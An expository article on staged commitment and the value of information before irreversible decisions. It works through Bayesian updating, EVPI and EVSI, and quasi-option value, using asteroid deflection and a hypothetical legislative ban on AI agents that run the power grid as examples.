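# Staged commitment under uncertainty: when to fund research or detection before a ban or a deflection mission

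## What staged commitment is

Staged commitment is an approach to large decisions under uncertainty in which decision-makers take cheap, informative actions first and move to expensive or hard-to-reverse ones only as the evidence justifies them. It is hardest to apply to dangers that may be enormous but may not exist. Two decisions about such dangers show why some people favor the approach and others distrust it.

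Asteroid defence raises the question of whether to build a deflector before anybody has found an asteroid that threatens the Earth. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, argued against doing so. They put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact during the next century at one in a few thousand. They favoured Spaceguard, a proposed telescope survey whose designers expected to catalogue more than 95 per cent of the threatening asteroids a kilometre or more across within 30 years, for $300 million. Such a survey would probably give many decades of warning, so humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting to build the deflector until astronomers found a threatening asteroid. Building it early would also give people the means to steer a harmless asteroid into the Earth. Johnson (1995), in *Preparing for Planetary Defense*, however, argued that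 the time to develop the technology had already come.

The other decision is whether to ban a kind of AI deployment before anybody has measured its dangers. Suppose electricity companies want AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, to operate parts of the grid. The agents may save money and prevent outages, but they may also fail all at once, in a way no engineer has seen before. A legislature can ban them now, or pay for tests and decide afterwards.

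The ban and the deflection mission are each the *full measure*, the expensive or hard-to-reverse action at the end of the sequence. An important difference between the two cases is that ten years of looking for asteroids does not change how many there are, while a country's grid may become unable to run without grid agents if companies keep installing them during ten years of testing.

### Acting now, or just waiting

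Under a staged plan for the grid agents, the legislature might first pay for a year of tests on a simulated grid. If the results exceed a level of concern it set in advance, it caps new installations and pays for closer study. If that study confirms the danger, the legislature bans the agents. It can stop at any step and spend nothing more.

The obvious alternative to staged commitment is to take the full measure now. This saves the time and money that study would take, and it is sometimes the right choice. MichaelA (2023) points out in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that delay often reduces the benefits of a good action and occasionally makes the action impossible. Someone who thinks an action is good, and who doesn't expect to know more or find it more worthwhile next year, should act now.

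Staged commitment differs from simply waiting because it funds investigation, such as telescopes or tests, before a decision on a ban or a deflection mission. The two are easy to confuse because neither produces a ban or a deflector in the first year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing where further information cannot resolve the ignorance. There are good reasons to wait other than learning about the danger. Sagan and Ostro, for example, expected a few decades of technical progress to make deflection both cheaper and safer. But a legislature that postpones a ban, funds no tests and names no result that would change its mind has in effect decided to allow the agents the ban would cover.

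Another option, the *restrict-first order*, bans the agents at the outset and lifts the ban if tests show they are safe. Under the *research-first order*, the companies carry on while the tests run. Comparing the two fairly requires a way to express how much a test result should change people's minds.

### How evidence changes an estimate

The standard tool is Bayes's rule. It starts from a *prior probability*, the probability a person assigns to a claim before seeing the new evidence. Evidence is any observation that would be more or less likely if the claim were true than if it were false. *Updating* means replacing the prior with the probability the rule gives after the observation.

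Suppose that, before testing, the legislature's advisers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the grid agents are dangerous. They have a test that flags 80 per cent of dangerous agents and 10 per cent of safe ones. Imagine 1,000 legislatures, each facing a case like this.

| | Test flags the agents | Test passes the agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Agents safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
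| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 legislatures that see a flag, 80 face a real danger, so a flag moves the probability from 10 per cent to 80/170, or about 47 per cent. A pass moves it down to 20/830, about 2.4 per cent. In symbols, with D for "dangerous" and F for "flagged":

P(D given F) = P(F given D) × P(D) / P(F) = (0.8 × 0.1) / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

The 47 per cent is lower than people tend to expect from a test that catches four dangerous agents in five. Safe agents outnumber dangerous ones nine to one at the start, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the dangerous agents do.

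The estimate has a 17 per cent chance of rising to 47 per cent and an 83 per cent chance of falling to 2.4 per cent, and the average of those results, weighted by their chances, is the original 10 per cent. Any honest estimate has this property. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981), in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, imposed the same condition on their forecasts of fuel costs, on the grounds that a true expected value should show no systematic tendency to rise or fall as information comes in. An adviser who feels sure that the tests will support a ban should therefore report more than 10 per cent today.

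The most common outcome of a study, in this example five times in six, is therefore that the legislature takes no further step. Weitzman and colleagues rejected the complaint, which critics will make here too, that money is wasted when a research programme stops after its first stage. They argued that the possibility of stopping made it sensible to begin a project with poor average prospects.

### Triggers, false alarms and lead time

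A *trigger* is a threshold of evidence, stated in advance, at which the next stage begins. If the legislature sets its trigger for a ban at a 40 per cent probability of danger, one flag is enough, but a trigger of 60 per cent requires a second flag from a fresh test. A retest of the 170 flagged cases flags 64 of the 80 dangerous ones and only 9 of the 90 safe ones, which raises the probability to 64/73, or about 88 per cent.

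A *false alarm* occurs when the evidence meets the trigger but the danger is absent. The higher trigger cuts false alarms from 90 to 9, but it raises the number of dangerous cases that escape the ban from 20 to 36 and requires time for another test. Eliminating both kinds of error would take a better test, not just a different trigger. These figures hold only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. If both use the same faulty simulator, the second flag adds much less evidence.

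The phrase "false alarm rate" is ambiguous. It can mean the share of safe agents that a test flags, which is 10 per cent in the example, or the share of flags that are mistaken, which is 53 per cent for single flags (90 out of 170). Somebody deciding whether to act on a flag needs the second figure. Asteroid surveys face a severe version of this problem. Sagan and Ostro expected thousands of asteroids to pass closer than the Moon before astronomers found one about to hit, and they feared that an anxious public would demand defences against objects that posed no threat.

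*Lead time* is the time between deciding on the full measure and its taking effect. It includes drafting and passing the ban, then removing the agents from the grid, or building a spacecraft and flying it to the asteroid. If the harm arrives within the lead time, the trigger came too late, however accurate the test. Sagan and Ostro's plan to survey first and build later has this weakness. Asteroids would give many decades of warning, but long-period comets, which fall in from far beyond the outermost planet, would give a few months. By their estimate, comets may make up as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard. They conceded the gap and judged a defence against such comets to be probably beyond what civilisation could afford, so their plan left that part of the risk unaddressed.

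For lead time to be useful, somebody must also decide to act. *Follow-through* is the probability that the people in charge take the full measure once the evidence meets its trigger. A legislature that set the trigger at 40 per cent in a calm year may call for another study instead when the evidence reaches that level.

### What makes a decision irreversible

The OECD chapter counts a decision as *irreversible* when it commits resources or creates costs that nobody can later recover or reverse. Read strictly, this covers nearly every decision, since even money spent on salaries can't be recovered. In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) treated reversibility as a matter of degree, defining the reversibility of a move from one state to another as the inverse of the direct cost of moving back. If moving back is impossible, the cost is infinite and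 reversibility is zero. Their example is a white cloth, which is easy to dye black but takes far more work to make white again.

MichaelA added that effects can fade without anybody undoing them. A politician's interest in a new issue may lapse once campaigners stop promoting it, which makes raising the issue more reversible than it looks. On this view, decision-makers should estimate how much of an action's effect would remain after they changed their minds and stopped.

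Both options in a decision can have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of global warming, where neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor the climate that existed before the warming can be recovered. The same is true of banning or allowing the grid agents. A legislature can repeal a ban, but the companies it bankrupted will not come back. It can also allow the agents and later order them out, but by then the engineers who knew how to run the grid by hand may have retired. The decision therefore depends on how hard each option would be to undo.

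### Research first or restrict first

Both orders involve study and let the result change the policy, but they differ in what people may do in the meantime. Under the research-first order, the companies install agents while the tests run, and the legislature restricts the agents if the evidence warrants it. The restrict-first order makes the companies wait, and the legislature relaxes the restriction if the evidence shows the agents to be safe. Drug licensing is a familiar example of restricting first, since a company may not sell a new drug until trials have satisfied the regulator.

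If safe agents are worth 1 unit a year, dangerous agents do damage worth L units a year, and the prior probability that the agents are dangerous is 10 per cent, then letting them run during a year of tests has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × L. That is positive as long as L is below 9. With a prior of 1 per cent, it is positive as long as L is below 99. Two people who agree completely about the value of testing can therefore disagree about whether the ban should come before the tests, because they differ over the prior or over how bad the damage might be. The calculation also assumes that the damage stops when the ban begins. Any harm that outlasts the ban counts for more than one year's worth, and so does any benefit that is permanently lost because of a year's delay.

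The orders again lead to different outcomes when the results are middling. Suppose a research-first legislature bans at 40 per cent, while a restrict-first one lifts its ban only below 2 per cent. Agents that have passed one test are at 2.4 per cent, so they run freely under the research-first rule but stay banned under the restrict-first rule until they pass a second test, which would lower the figure to about 0.5 per cent. Between 2 and 40 per cent, the outcome depends on the starting position. Untested agents, at 10 per cent, begin in that range and stay there if the research is never done or is inconclusive.

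Who does the research may change as well, because a company that cannot sell until it has shown safety has much more reason to pay for prompt tests than one that is already selling. But some evidence, such as how often installed agents cause accidents, comes only from use, so a complete ban can cut off the information that would justify lifting it. A small pilot is the usual compromise. Schubert and Garfinkel, and also MichaelA, recommended trying a limited version of a risky step before taking it in full.

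Economic theory does not show whether research or restriction should come first in general. The OECD chapter describes a common research-first argument, for postponing controls on greenhouse gases until the science improves. It also cites a restrict-first argument from Wesseler (2000), who suggested that the prospect of learning more gives value to postponing genetically modified crops in Europe. Both are arguments for delaying an irreversible action until more is known, but in the first that action is imposing the controls and in the second it is introducing the crops.

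### Where the idea comes from

The formal version began in environmental economics in 1974, when Arrow and Fisher (in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Henry explained why expecting to learn more favours delaying an irreversible choice. Economists use the term *quasi-option value* for the extra value that expected learning gives to keeping a choice open.

The idea of stages comes from work on research budgets. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, asked when a funder should pay for the next step of a project that it can abandon at any time. One of their examples is an oil company that can commission a seismographic test before it builds a rig. The test doesn't change how much oil is in the ground, but it can be worth buying even if drilling looks unprofitable on average, because the company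 will drill only if the result is encouraging. Weitzman and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the American government's plans to make liquid fuel from coal, when cost estimates ran from $24 to $80 a barrel. Officials had been debating a crash programme to build a whole industry. Weitzman and colleagues argued that the better question was whether the fuels looked promising enough to justify further study.

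Writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, later drew on this literature. *Option value*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the idea is used to argue for reducing such risks. The forum is a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources. Option value matters here because extinction would leave nobody to make a better-informed choice later. Schubert and Garfinkel applied the reasoning to the effective altruism movement's own strategy, such as whether to grow large or take a political side.

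One reader replied to their post that its title was hard to disagree with because it was close to a tautology. The reader had a point, since hardly anybody objects to keeping options open when doing so has no downside and the missing facts are coming. Sagan and Ostro disagreed with Johnson about whether an asteroid search meets those conditions. The legislature would have to answer the same question about grid agents under worse conditions, with the companies installing more of them each month. When does learning first lower the risk, and when does it only delay action?

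## What information is worth before a decision

Before paying for a study, a decision-maker can estimate whether it would be worth its price by comparing the expected cost of deciding now with the expected cost of deciding after the study. The difference is the *value of information*, and a study that costs more than this isn't worth buying.

### A worked example

Suppose a technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and the legislature allows it, the loss will be 1,000 units. A ban prevents that loss but causes a loss of 150 units whether or not the technology is dangerous. Allowing the technology has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 units, so a legislature that has to decide today should ban it.

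A study is available that raises an alarm in 80 per cent of dangerous cases and 10 per cent of safe ones. The possible results have these probabilities:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Safe | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

After an alarm, the probability of danger is 0.16/0.24, or about 67 per cent. Allowing the technology would then cost 667 in expectation, so the legislature bans it for 150. If there is no alarm, the probability is 0.04/0.76, about 5.3 per cent. Allowing it now costs only 53 in expectation, so the legislature allows it. The expected cost of studying first is therefore

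0.24 × 150 + 0.76 × 52.6 = 36 + 40 = 76

The legislature's lowest expected cost is 150 without the study and 76 with it, so the study is worth up to 150 − 76 = 74. With a perfect study, the legislature would impose a ban only if the danger was real. Its expected cost would then be 0.2 × 150 = 30, so the perfect study would be worth 150 − 30 = 120, the most that any research on the danger could be worth.

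Studying first lowers the total expected cost here by avoiding unnecessary bans. Whether it also makes people safer depends on what the legislature would have done without the study. Here it would have banned the technology and faced no danger, so studying first raises the chance of harm from zero to 4 per cent, which is the chance that the study misses a real danger and the full loss follows. If the prior had been 10 per cent, the legislature would have allowed the technology without a study, and studying first would have cut the chance of harm from 10 per cent to 2.

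### The general formulas

The formulas for any number of options and possible facts are:

EVPI = min_d E[K(d, θ)] − E[min_d K(d, θ)]

EVSI = min_d E[K(d, θ)] − E_y{min_d E[K(d, θ) given y]}

EVPI is the expected value of perfect information. EVSI is the expected value of sample information, where sample information is what a real, imperfect study provides. d is an option, here banning or allowing the technology, and θ is the unknown fact, here whether the technology is dangerous. K(d, θ) is the cost of option d if the fact is θ. E is the average over the possible facts, weighted by their probabilities, and min_d is the lowest value across the options. y is the study's result, and "given y" means that the average uses the probabilities as updated after that result. E_y is the average over the results the study might produce.

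Both formulas start with the cost of the best decision today, which is 150 in the example. The formula for perfect information subtracts 30 from this, and the formula for the study subtracts 76. In *Value of Information*, Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019) give the formulas in this cost-minimising form and credit the statisticians Raiffa and Schlaifer with first setting out the ideas in detail.

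### Information that cannot change the decision

Banning and allowing have the same expected cost when the probability of danger equals the cost of the ban divided by the loss, which is 150/1,000, or 15 per cent. The legislature should ban if the probability is higher than that and allow if it is lower.

A poorer study might detect 60 per cent of dangers and raise an alarm in half of all safe cases. An alarm would then move the probability of danger from 20 to 23 per cent, and no alarm would move it to just under 17 per cent. Both figures are above 15 per cent, so the legislature would ban the technology and pay 150 whatever the study found, and the study would be worth nothing to this decision.

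More generally, a study's EVSI is zero if the same option is best after every possible result. The second term of the EVSI formula is then the average of that option's updated costs. Because updated probabilities average back to the prior, this average equals the option's cost today, so the two terms cancel. The study may still be useful for another decision or for science.

Doctors use this rule to decide whether to order a test. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* recommends treating patients without this rapid tuberculosis test when the probability of disease would still be high enough to justify treatment after a negative result.

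A legislature might also study how much the ban would cost. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes a version of the formula, the expected value of partial perfect information, which gives the most that research on one uncertain quantity could be worth. Suppose the ban is equally likely to cost 110 or 190. The legislature would ban in both cases, since allowing costs 200, so finding out the true cost is worth nothing. If the two possibilities are 50 and 250, it would ban at 50 and allow at 250. The expected cost falls from 150 to 125, so knowing the ban's cost is worth 25, far less than the 120 for knowing whether the danger is real.

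How well the remedy works can matter more. In the example, a ban that prevented less than 75 per cent of the loss would be worse than no ban. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a modelling paper on the pace of AI development, examines a regulator who wants to promise both a limit on risk and a date by which development will finish. In the model, no rule allows the regulator to make both promises without ruling out that safety research is half as productive as estimated, but a regulator who can rule out anything below the estimate can make both while giving up little. Here the valuable research measures how well safety work reduces the hazard.

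### When the study stops being worthwhile

The value of the study changes with the prior. This table varies the prior and keeps the error rates, the loss and the cost of the ban the same as before.

| Prior probability of danger | Best choice without a study | Its expected cost | Expected cost of following the study | Value of the study | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Allow | 10 | 18 | 0 | 8.5 |
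| 5% | Allow | 50 | 30 | 20 | 42.5 |
| 15% | Either | 150 | 61 | 89 | 127.5 |
| 20% | Ban | 150 | 76 | 74 | 120 |
| 40% | Ban | 150 | 137 | 13 | 90 |
| 50% | Ban | 150 | 168 | 0 | 75 |

At 1 per cent, even an alarm leaves the danger too unlikely to justify a ban. At 50 per cent, no alarm still leaves it too likely to allow. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, set out formulas for the two limits. Write C for the cost of the ban, L for the loss, H for the share of dangers the study detects and F for the share of safe cases in which it gives a false alarm. Then:

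lower limit = FC / [FC + H(L − C)] = 15/695 ≈ 2.2%

upper limit = (1 − F)C / [(1 − F)C + (1 − H)(L − C)] = 135/305 ≈ 44.3%

These limits apply to a free study. A study that costs 30 is worth funding only when the prior is between about 6.5 and 34 per cent.

The study is worth most at a prior of 15 per cent, where the legislature is indifferent between banning and allowing. There it provides H − F, or 70 per cent, of the value of perfect information. Similarly, CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that the value of forecasts, relative to a perfect forecast, peaks where the event's probability equals the ratio of cost to loss.

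A second formula shows the effect of the error rates. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, uses it for storm and frost warnings, where a person can pay to take precautions or risk a larger loss. With p for the prior, the expected cost of following the study is

pL − p(L − C)H + (1 − p)CF = 200 − 170H + 120F

This gives 76 for the original study. The study has some value as long as its detection rate is above about 36 per cent with false alarms at 10 per cent, or its false alarm rate is below about 72 per cent with detection at 80 per cent. A fairly crude study can therefore be worth having when the decision is close, provided that it is cheap and quick, adds no danger, and people act on its alarms.

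Many studies are expensive and slow. *Recommended approaches in the application of toxicogenomics to derive points of departure* reports a US National Toxicology Program estimate that the standard rodent cancer test uses 860 animals, costs $2–4 million and takes five years. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) describes a classic analysis of that test, which sorted chemicals in the same way as the table of alarms above and found that the test was not cost-effective for most of them.

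### Missed dangers and false alarms

When the study misses a danger, the legislature loses 1,000 where a ban would have cost 150, so the mistake costs 850. A false alarm costs 150 because it leads to an unnecessary ban. If the loss were 10,000, a missed danger would cost 9,850, but a false alarm would still cost 150. The damage from a false alarm is limited to the cost of the ban, with no comparable limit for a missed danger.

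As a result, the same study can lose its value as the possible loss grows. With a prior of 20 per cent and a loss of 2,000, the original study is worth 34, less than half its value in the base example. At a loss of 2,850 it is worth nothing, because the 5.3 per cent chance of danger that remains when there is no alarm is enough to justify a ban. Eliminating false alarms doesn't help much. With a loss of 10,000 and no false alarms, the probability of danger after a clean result would still be 4.8 per cent, and the legislature should ban at anything above 1.5 per cent. Perfect information is still worth 120, so research can be worthwhile in such cases, but the study would have to detect about 95 per cent of dangers to be worth anything.

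Doctors' decisions show the same pattern. De Rooij and colleagues review a study by Boyles and colleagues, who gave clinicians hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis and inferred from the clinicians' choices when they would treat. For a stable patient in hospital, the rapid test could affect treatment if the probability of disease was between 8.2 and 97 per cent. For an unstable patient, who might die if the doctor wrongly withheld treatment, the upper limit was 23 per cent. Above that, the clinicians' own standards implied treating without waiting for the test.

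A large loss doesn't always make detection the priority, because false alarms can be much more common than missed dangers. In the base example, raising the detection rate by one percentage point saves 1.7, and cutting the false alarm rate by one point saves 1.2. If the prior is 1 per cent, the saving from better detection falls to about 0.09, while the saving from fewer false alarms rises to about 1.5. Stephenson finds that, as an event becomes rarer, the expected loss depends more and more on false alarms. Missed dangers matter more only when the loss is large enough to offset their rarity.

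He also finds that someone who cares more about the worst outcomes than the average does better by accepting more false alarms. In his example of 30 daily forecasts, the average loss is lowest with false alarms on 8 per cent of safe days, but keeping the loss low in the worst 1 per cent of months requires false alarms on 23 per cent. A legislature deciding on a single ban cannot average its losses over many months, which is a reason to take the second figure seriously.

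It can also be rational to act when most alarms are false. With a threshold of 15 per cent, the legislature should act on an alarm even if up to 85 per cent of alarms are false. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, observe that the villagers in the fable stopped responding when about 67 per cent of alarms were false, apparently without comparing the costs.

### Measuring information without pricing lives

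All these calculations need a figure for the loss. For ordinary risks, governments often use a *value of a statistical life*, which represents what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. In *Value of GCR Information*, a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute paper, Barrett (2017) argued that this measure may be inappropriate for a catastrophe that could destroy civilisation. He noted that published estimates of the value of preventing one ranged from $10 billion to infinity.

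Barrett instead measured options by cost-effectiveness, meaning how much each one reduces the annual probability of a global catastrophe per dollar. Research can point to an option that gives more reduction per dollar. It is worth buying up to the price at which that advantage disappears. Let R be the reduction in annual probability that the best option achieves, c its cost, and w the most that the research is worth, with the subscripts b and a for before and after the research. Then:

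R_b / c_b = R_a / (c_a + w), so w = c_b × R_a / R_b − c_a

Barrett measures the value of research as the expected value of w, the most that could be spent on it without lowering the risk reduction per dollar. Suppose the best option before research costs $10 billion and cuts the annual probability of a global catastrophe by two in a million, and research would identify an option at the same price that cuts it by three in a million. At the first option's cost per unit of risk reduction, a cut of three in a million would cost $15 billion, so the research is worth up to $5 billion. Nobody has to put a value on avoiding a catastrophe, because that value multiplies the risk reduction both with and without research and cancels out. This works only if every global catastrophe counts as equally bad.

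He illustrated the method with two options. Finding and deflecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion. Storing a year's food for all of humanity would cost $1,800 billion, but the food would also help after the impact of a dark comet or a nuclear war. When he included nuclear war, there was an 80 per cent probability that the food stockpile was more cost-effective, and perfect information was worth $2 billion. When he excluded nuclear war, there was a 99.9 per cent probability that asteroid deflection was more cost-effective, and perfect information was worth $400 million.

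The second figure is hard to accept. If research has only one chance in a thousand of changing the choice, the change would have to be worth $400 billion for the research to be worth $400 million. That is over 50 times the cost of the asteroid programme. Barrett wrote that research can have positive value under his formula even when the best option stays the same. This conflicts with the standard result and with the earlier argument that research on one option doesn't, on average, change the risk reduction expected from it. The $400 million may therefore reflect how the calculation averages ratios more than any improvement in the decision. Barrett called the model notional and intended it only to illustrate the method.

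Cost-effectiveness also doesn't determine how much safety to buy. On Barrett's figures without nuclear war, the food stockpile would remove roughly 12 times as much risk as asteroid deflection for 240 times the money. Deflection has the better ratio, but that doesn't settle whether the extra safety is worth another $1,792.5 billion. Somebody must set a budget or a target level of risk and decide which catastrophes to include. Including nuclear war reversed the ranking.

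For the same reason, the measure cannot show whether a ban is better than no ban, which depends on whether avoiding the danger is worth 150. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that governments should base catastrophe policy on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, including its prices, and that the interests of people alive today already justify much more spending. Hagiwara and colleagues caution that the price put on a life can strongly affect the result. But a decision-maker may not need an exact price. In the base example, if the study is free, the best plan for any loss between 225 and 2,850 is to study first and follow the result, so legislators whose estimates differ by a factor of ten within that range can still agree to fund the study.

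## Irreversible choices and the case for waiting

A study can help only if the decision is still open when the result arrives. While the study runs, a legislature has to either allow the technology or forbid it, and one of these choices may be irreversible. Arrow, Fisher and Henry asked how that should affect the earlier choice. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) describes Arrow and Fisher's example, in which the authorities can either preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, and have to choose before they know what each use is worth. If they preserve the forest, they can still log it later, but they can't restore it after logging.

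### A release that nobody can undo

Suppose a company wants to release an engineered organism. The release brings a gain of 10 in the first period, and nobody can recall the organism afterwards. In the second period everybody learns whether having it in the wild is worth +100 or −120, which are equally likely. If the legislature allows the release now, the expected value is

10 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 120 = 0

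If the legislature holds the organism back, it gives up the 10. It can then allow the release in the second period if the news is good and refuse if the news is bad, which is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

If no news were coming, holding would be worth 0, because a release in the second period would have an expected value of −10 and the legislature would do better never to allow it. The prospect of learning therefore raises the value of holding from 0 to 50, and this increase is the *quasi-option value*. Learning adds nothing to the value of releasing now, because the legislature could not act on the news.

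Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the general version. Let x₁ be 1 if the release happens in the first period and 0 if it does not, and let x₂ be 1 if the organism is in the wild in the second period. Irreversibility means that x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. With u₁ and u₂ for welfare in the two periods and θ for the unknown fact:

release now = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]

hold, with learning = u₁(0) + E[max over x₂ of u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

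hold, without learning = u₁(0) + max over x₂ of E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

The quasi-option value is the second line minus the third. It is the value of information from the earlier formulas, calculated assuming the legislature holds off. It is never negative, because someone who chooses after hearing the news can always make the choice they would have made without it.

Holding can be the worse choice even when the quasi-option value is positive. If the first-period gain were 80, releasing now would be worth 70, while holding would be worth 50. A legislature that ignored the prospect of learning would give up a first-period gain of at most 10 in order to hold, while one that considered it would give up as much as 60. The difference between these limits is the quasi-option value of 50.

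The 60 is the expected loss that holding avoids, 0.5 × 120. The size of the good outcome does not affect it, because the legislature gets the 100 whether it allows the release now or after good news. The possibility that the organism is worth 1,000 is therefore not a reason to release it early, provided that waiting one period loses only 10.

The quasi-option value depends heavily on the quality of the information. It falls from 50 to 33 with the imperfect study from the earlier examples, and to zero if the study never reports.

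### When delay keeps the options open

Now suppose the irreversible step is the restriction. Restricting a technology costs 60, which nobody can recover because the companies close and their staff disperse. In the next period, the harm from leaving the technology unrestricted proves to be either 100 or 0, with equal probability. Never restricting therefore leads to an expected harm of 50, which is less than the cost of restricting now. If a restriction in the next period would still prevent all the harm, the legislature can wait and restrict only if the harm proves real, at an expected cost of 0.5 × 60 = 30. The quasi-option value is 50 − 30 = 20, and here it favours delay.

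The prospect of learning favours whichever choice keeps more options open, which economists call the *irreversibility effect*. That choice was restraint for the organism, and here it is leaving the technology alone for another period. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, credit Arrow, Fisher and Henry with establishing the effect for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of the activity.

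The cost of 30 depends on late action working as well as early action. Raise the possible harm to 140, so that restricting now, at 60, is better than never restricting, at 70. If a late restriction prevents only a share s of the harm, learning first costs

0.5 × [60 + 140 × (1 − s)] = 100 − 70s

Learning first costs less than restricting now, which costs 60, only if s, the share of the harm that a late restriction would prevent, is above about 57 per cent. If it prevented half, learning first would cost 65, and the legislature should restrict now. If it prevented less than 43 per cent, a late restriction would not be worth its own cost, so the legislature would never use what it had learned.

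Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, call a period *critical* if decision-makers who fail to act in it expect that acting will never be worthwhile afterwards, whatever they learn. They were studying water pollution. When nutrients build up in a lake, another species may replace the trout and keep their place after the water is clean again. Information that arrives after a critical period is useless to someone who did not act in it, so the prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting. For the grid agents, the critical period might be the last year in which enough engineers still know how to run the grid by hand.

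The result is less clear if there will be one more chance to act before the damage becomes permanent. Fisher and Hanemann showed that the prospect of learning can then strengthen or weaken the case for immediate control. They suspected that it usually strengthens the case, but regarded this as a question for case studies. They also assumed that the information arrives whatever the decision-maker does, which is wrong if people can learn about a technology only by using it.

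They judged irreversibility by whether reversing a decision would be worthwhile, not by whether it was physically possible. An owner can convert a lakeside steel mill into a bowling alley, but if that would never pay, the decision to build the mill is irreversible in practice. The loss of the trout is physically permanent, but it might not make a period critical if the trout matter little compared with the decision-maker's other aims.

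### Epstein's condition and the exceptions

Many decisions are a matter of degree. A legislature might allow the organism's release in a tenth of the country, and the benefits might not be proportional to the area. Epstein (1980) found a condition that shows whether the prospect of better information raises or lowers the first-period choice.

Let x be the amount released in the first period and q the probabilities that the legislature assigns to the possible facts after hearing the news. Let J(x, q) be the best expected result it can then achieve in the second period, and J_x the slope of J, meaning the change in that result from releasing slightly more at the start. Provided that J is smooth and concave in x:

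if J_x is concave in q, better information lowers the best x or leaves it unchanged;

if J_x is convex in q, better information raises the best x or leaves it unchanged.

Better information spreads the possible values of q further apart, while their average stays at the prior. The future value of an extra unit of early release is concave in q, so a wider spread lowers its average, and the legislature releases less.

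In the organism example, let q be the probability of the good outcome. The expected value of having the organism everywhere is then m = 100q − 120(1 − q). If m is positive, the legislature will complete the release in the second period anyway, so an extra unit of early release changes nothing. If m is negative, the extra unit adds a loss that the legislature cannot undo. The slope J_x is therefore the lower of m and zero, which is a concave function of q. Without news, m and the slope are both −10. With full news, the slope is 0 half the time and −120 the other half, an average of −60. Learning therefore raises the expected future loss of complete early release from 10 to 60, while the immediate gain is still 10.

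Epstein also found a case in which the irreversibility effect fails. A saver will learn next year what return her savings will earn from then on. Saving more this year keeps more options open, because she can spend the money later. But if she strongly prefers steady consumption from year to year, the prospect of learning makes her save less. She expects the information to help her divide her money better between the later years, and she spends more now so that this year benefits too.

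Other economists argued that failures are common. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) concluded that the effect fails for a class of decision-makers whose relative risk aversion, a standard measure of dislike of risk, is constant and above 1. Freixas and Laffont (1984) gave a numerical example in which benefits do not rise to a single peak and better information leads to the less flexible choice. Narain and colleagues replied that the conditions in both papers guarantee the effect, but that it can also occur when they fail. When they changed one benefit function in Freixas and Laffont's example, the effect returned even though the condition still failed.

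They accepted that the saver was an exception but thought her case was special. The irreversibility effect holds when people evaluate an investment in the usual way, by adding up its discounted benefits over time with no preference for a steady flow. In their simulations, the effect failed because the saver was unwilling to move consumption between years, however averse she was to risk. This supported Kolstad's (1996) argument that the effect is separate from risk aversion.

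Their reply is less satisfying for a firm that must buy its machines before it knows the price of its product. The firm can hire workers afterwards but can't change its stock of machines. Epstein showed that the prospect of learning can lead it to buy more machines or fewer, and concluded that the effect fails. Narain and colleagues answered that flexibility should mean the range of output the firm can still produce. Fewer machines give a wider range if workers can easily replace machines, and more machines do if they can't. Under this definition, the firm chooses the flexible option in both cases. This preserves the effect but gives less guidance to someone who knows only that the purchase is irreversible, because identifying the flexible option requires knowing how easily workers can replace machines.

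*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper published by Resources for the Future, gives a condition that is easier to use. The effect holds if the value of information rises with flexibility. Checking this means comparing what the news would be worth after each possible first move. For the organism, it is worth 50 after holding and nothing after releasing. For the restriction, it is worth 20 after waiting and nothing after restricting. If the news would be valuable after both moves, the irreversibility of one of them is not enough to determine which move the prospect of learning favors.

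### Two meanings of option value

Investment theory has its own option value, which Dixit and Pindyck made widely known in 1994. Fisher tried to show in 2000 that it equals the quasi-option value, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two differ. Traeger relates them using two further quantities. The *net present value* is the value of releasing now minus the value of never releasing. The *simple option value* is the value of being able to release later, even if we learn nothing new, compared with never releasing.

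Dixit and Pindyck's option value compares two situations. In one, the decision-maker can release now or wait and learn, and in the other the choice is now or never. It is the best result in the first situation minus the best result in the second. In the following cases the bad outcome is always −120:

| First-period gain | Good outcome | Net present value | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Dixit and Pindyck's value | Best choice |
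|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | Hold |
| 30 | 140 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 30 | Hold |
| 80 | 100 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 0 | Release now |

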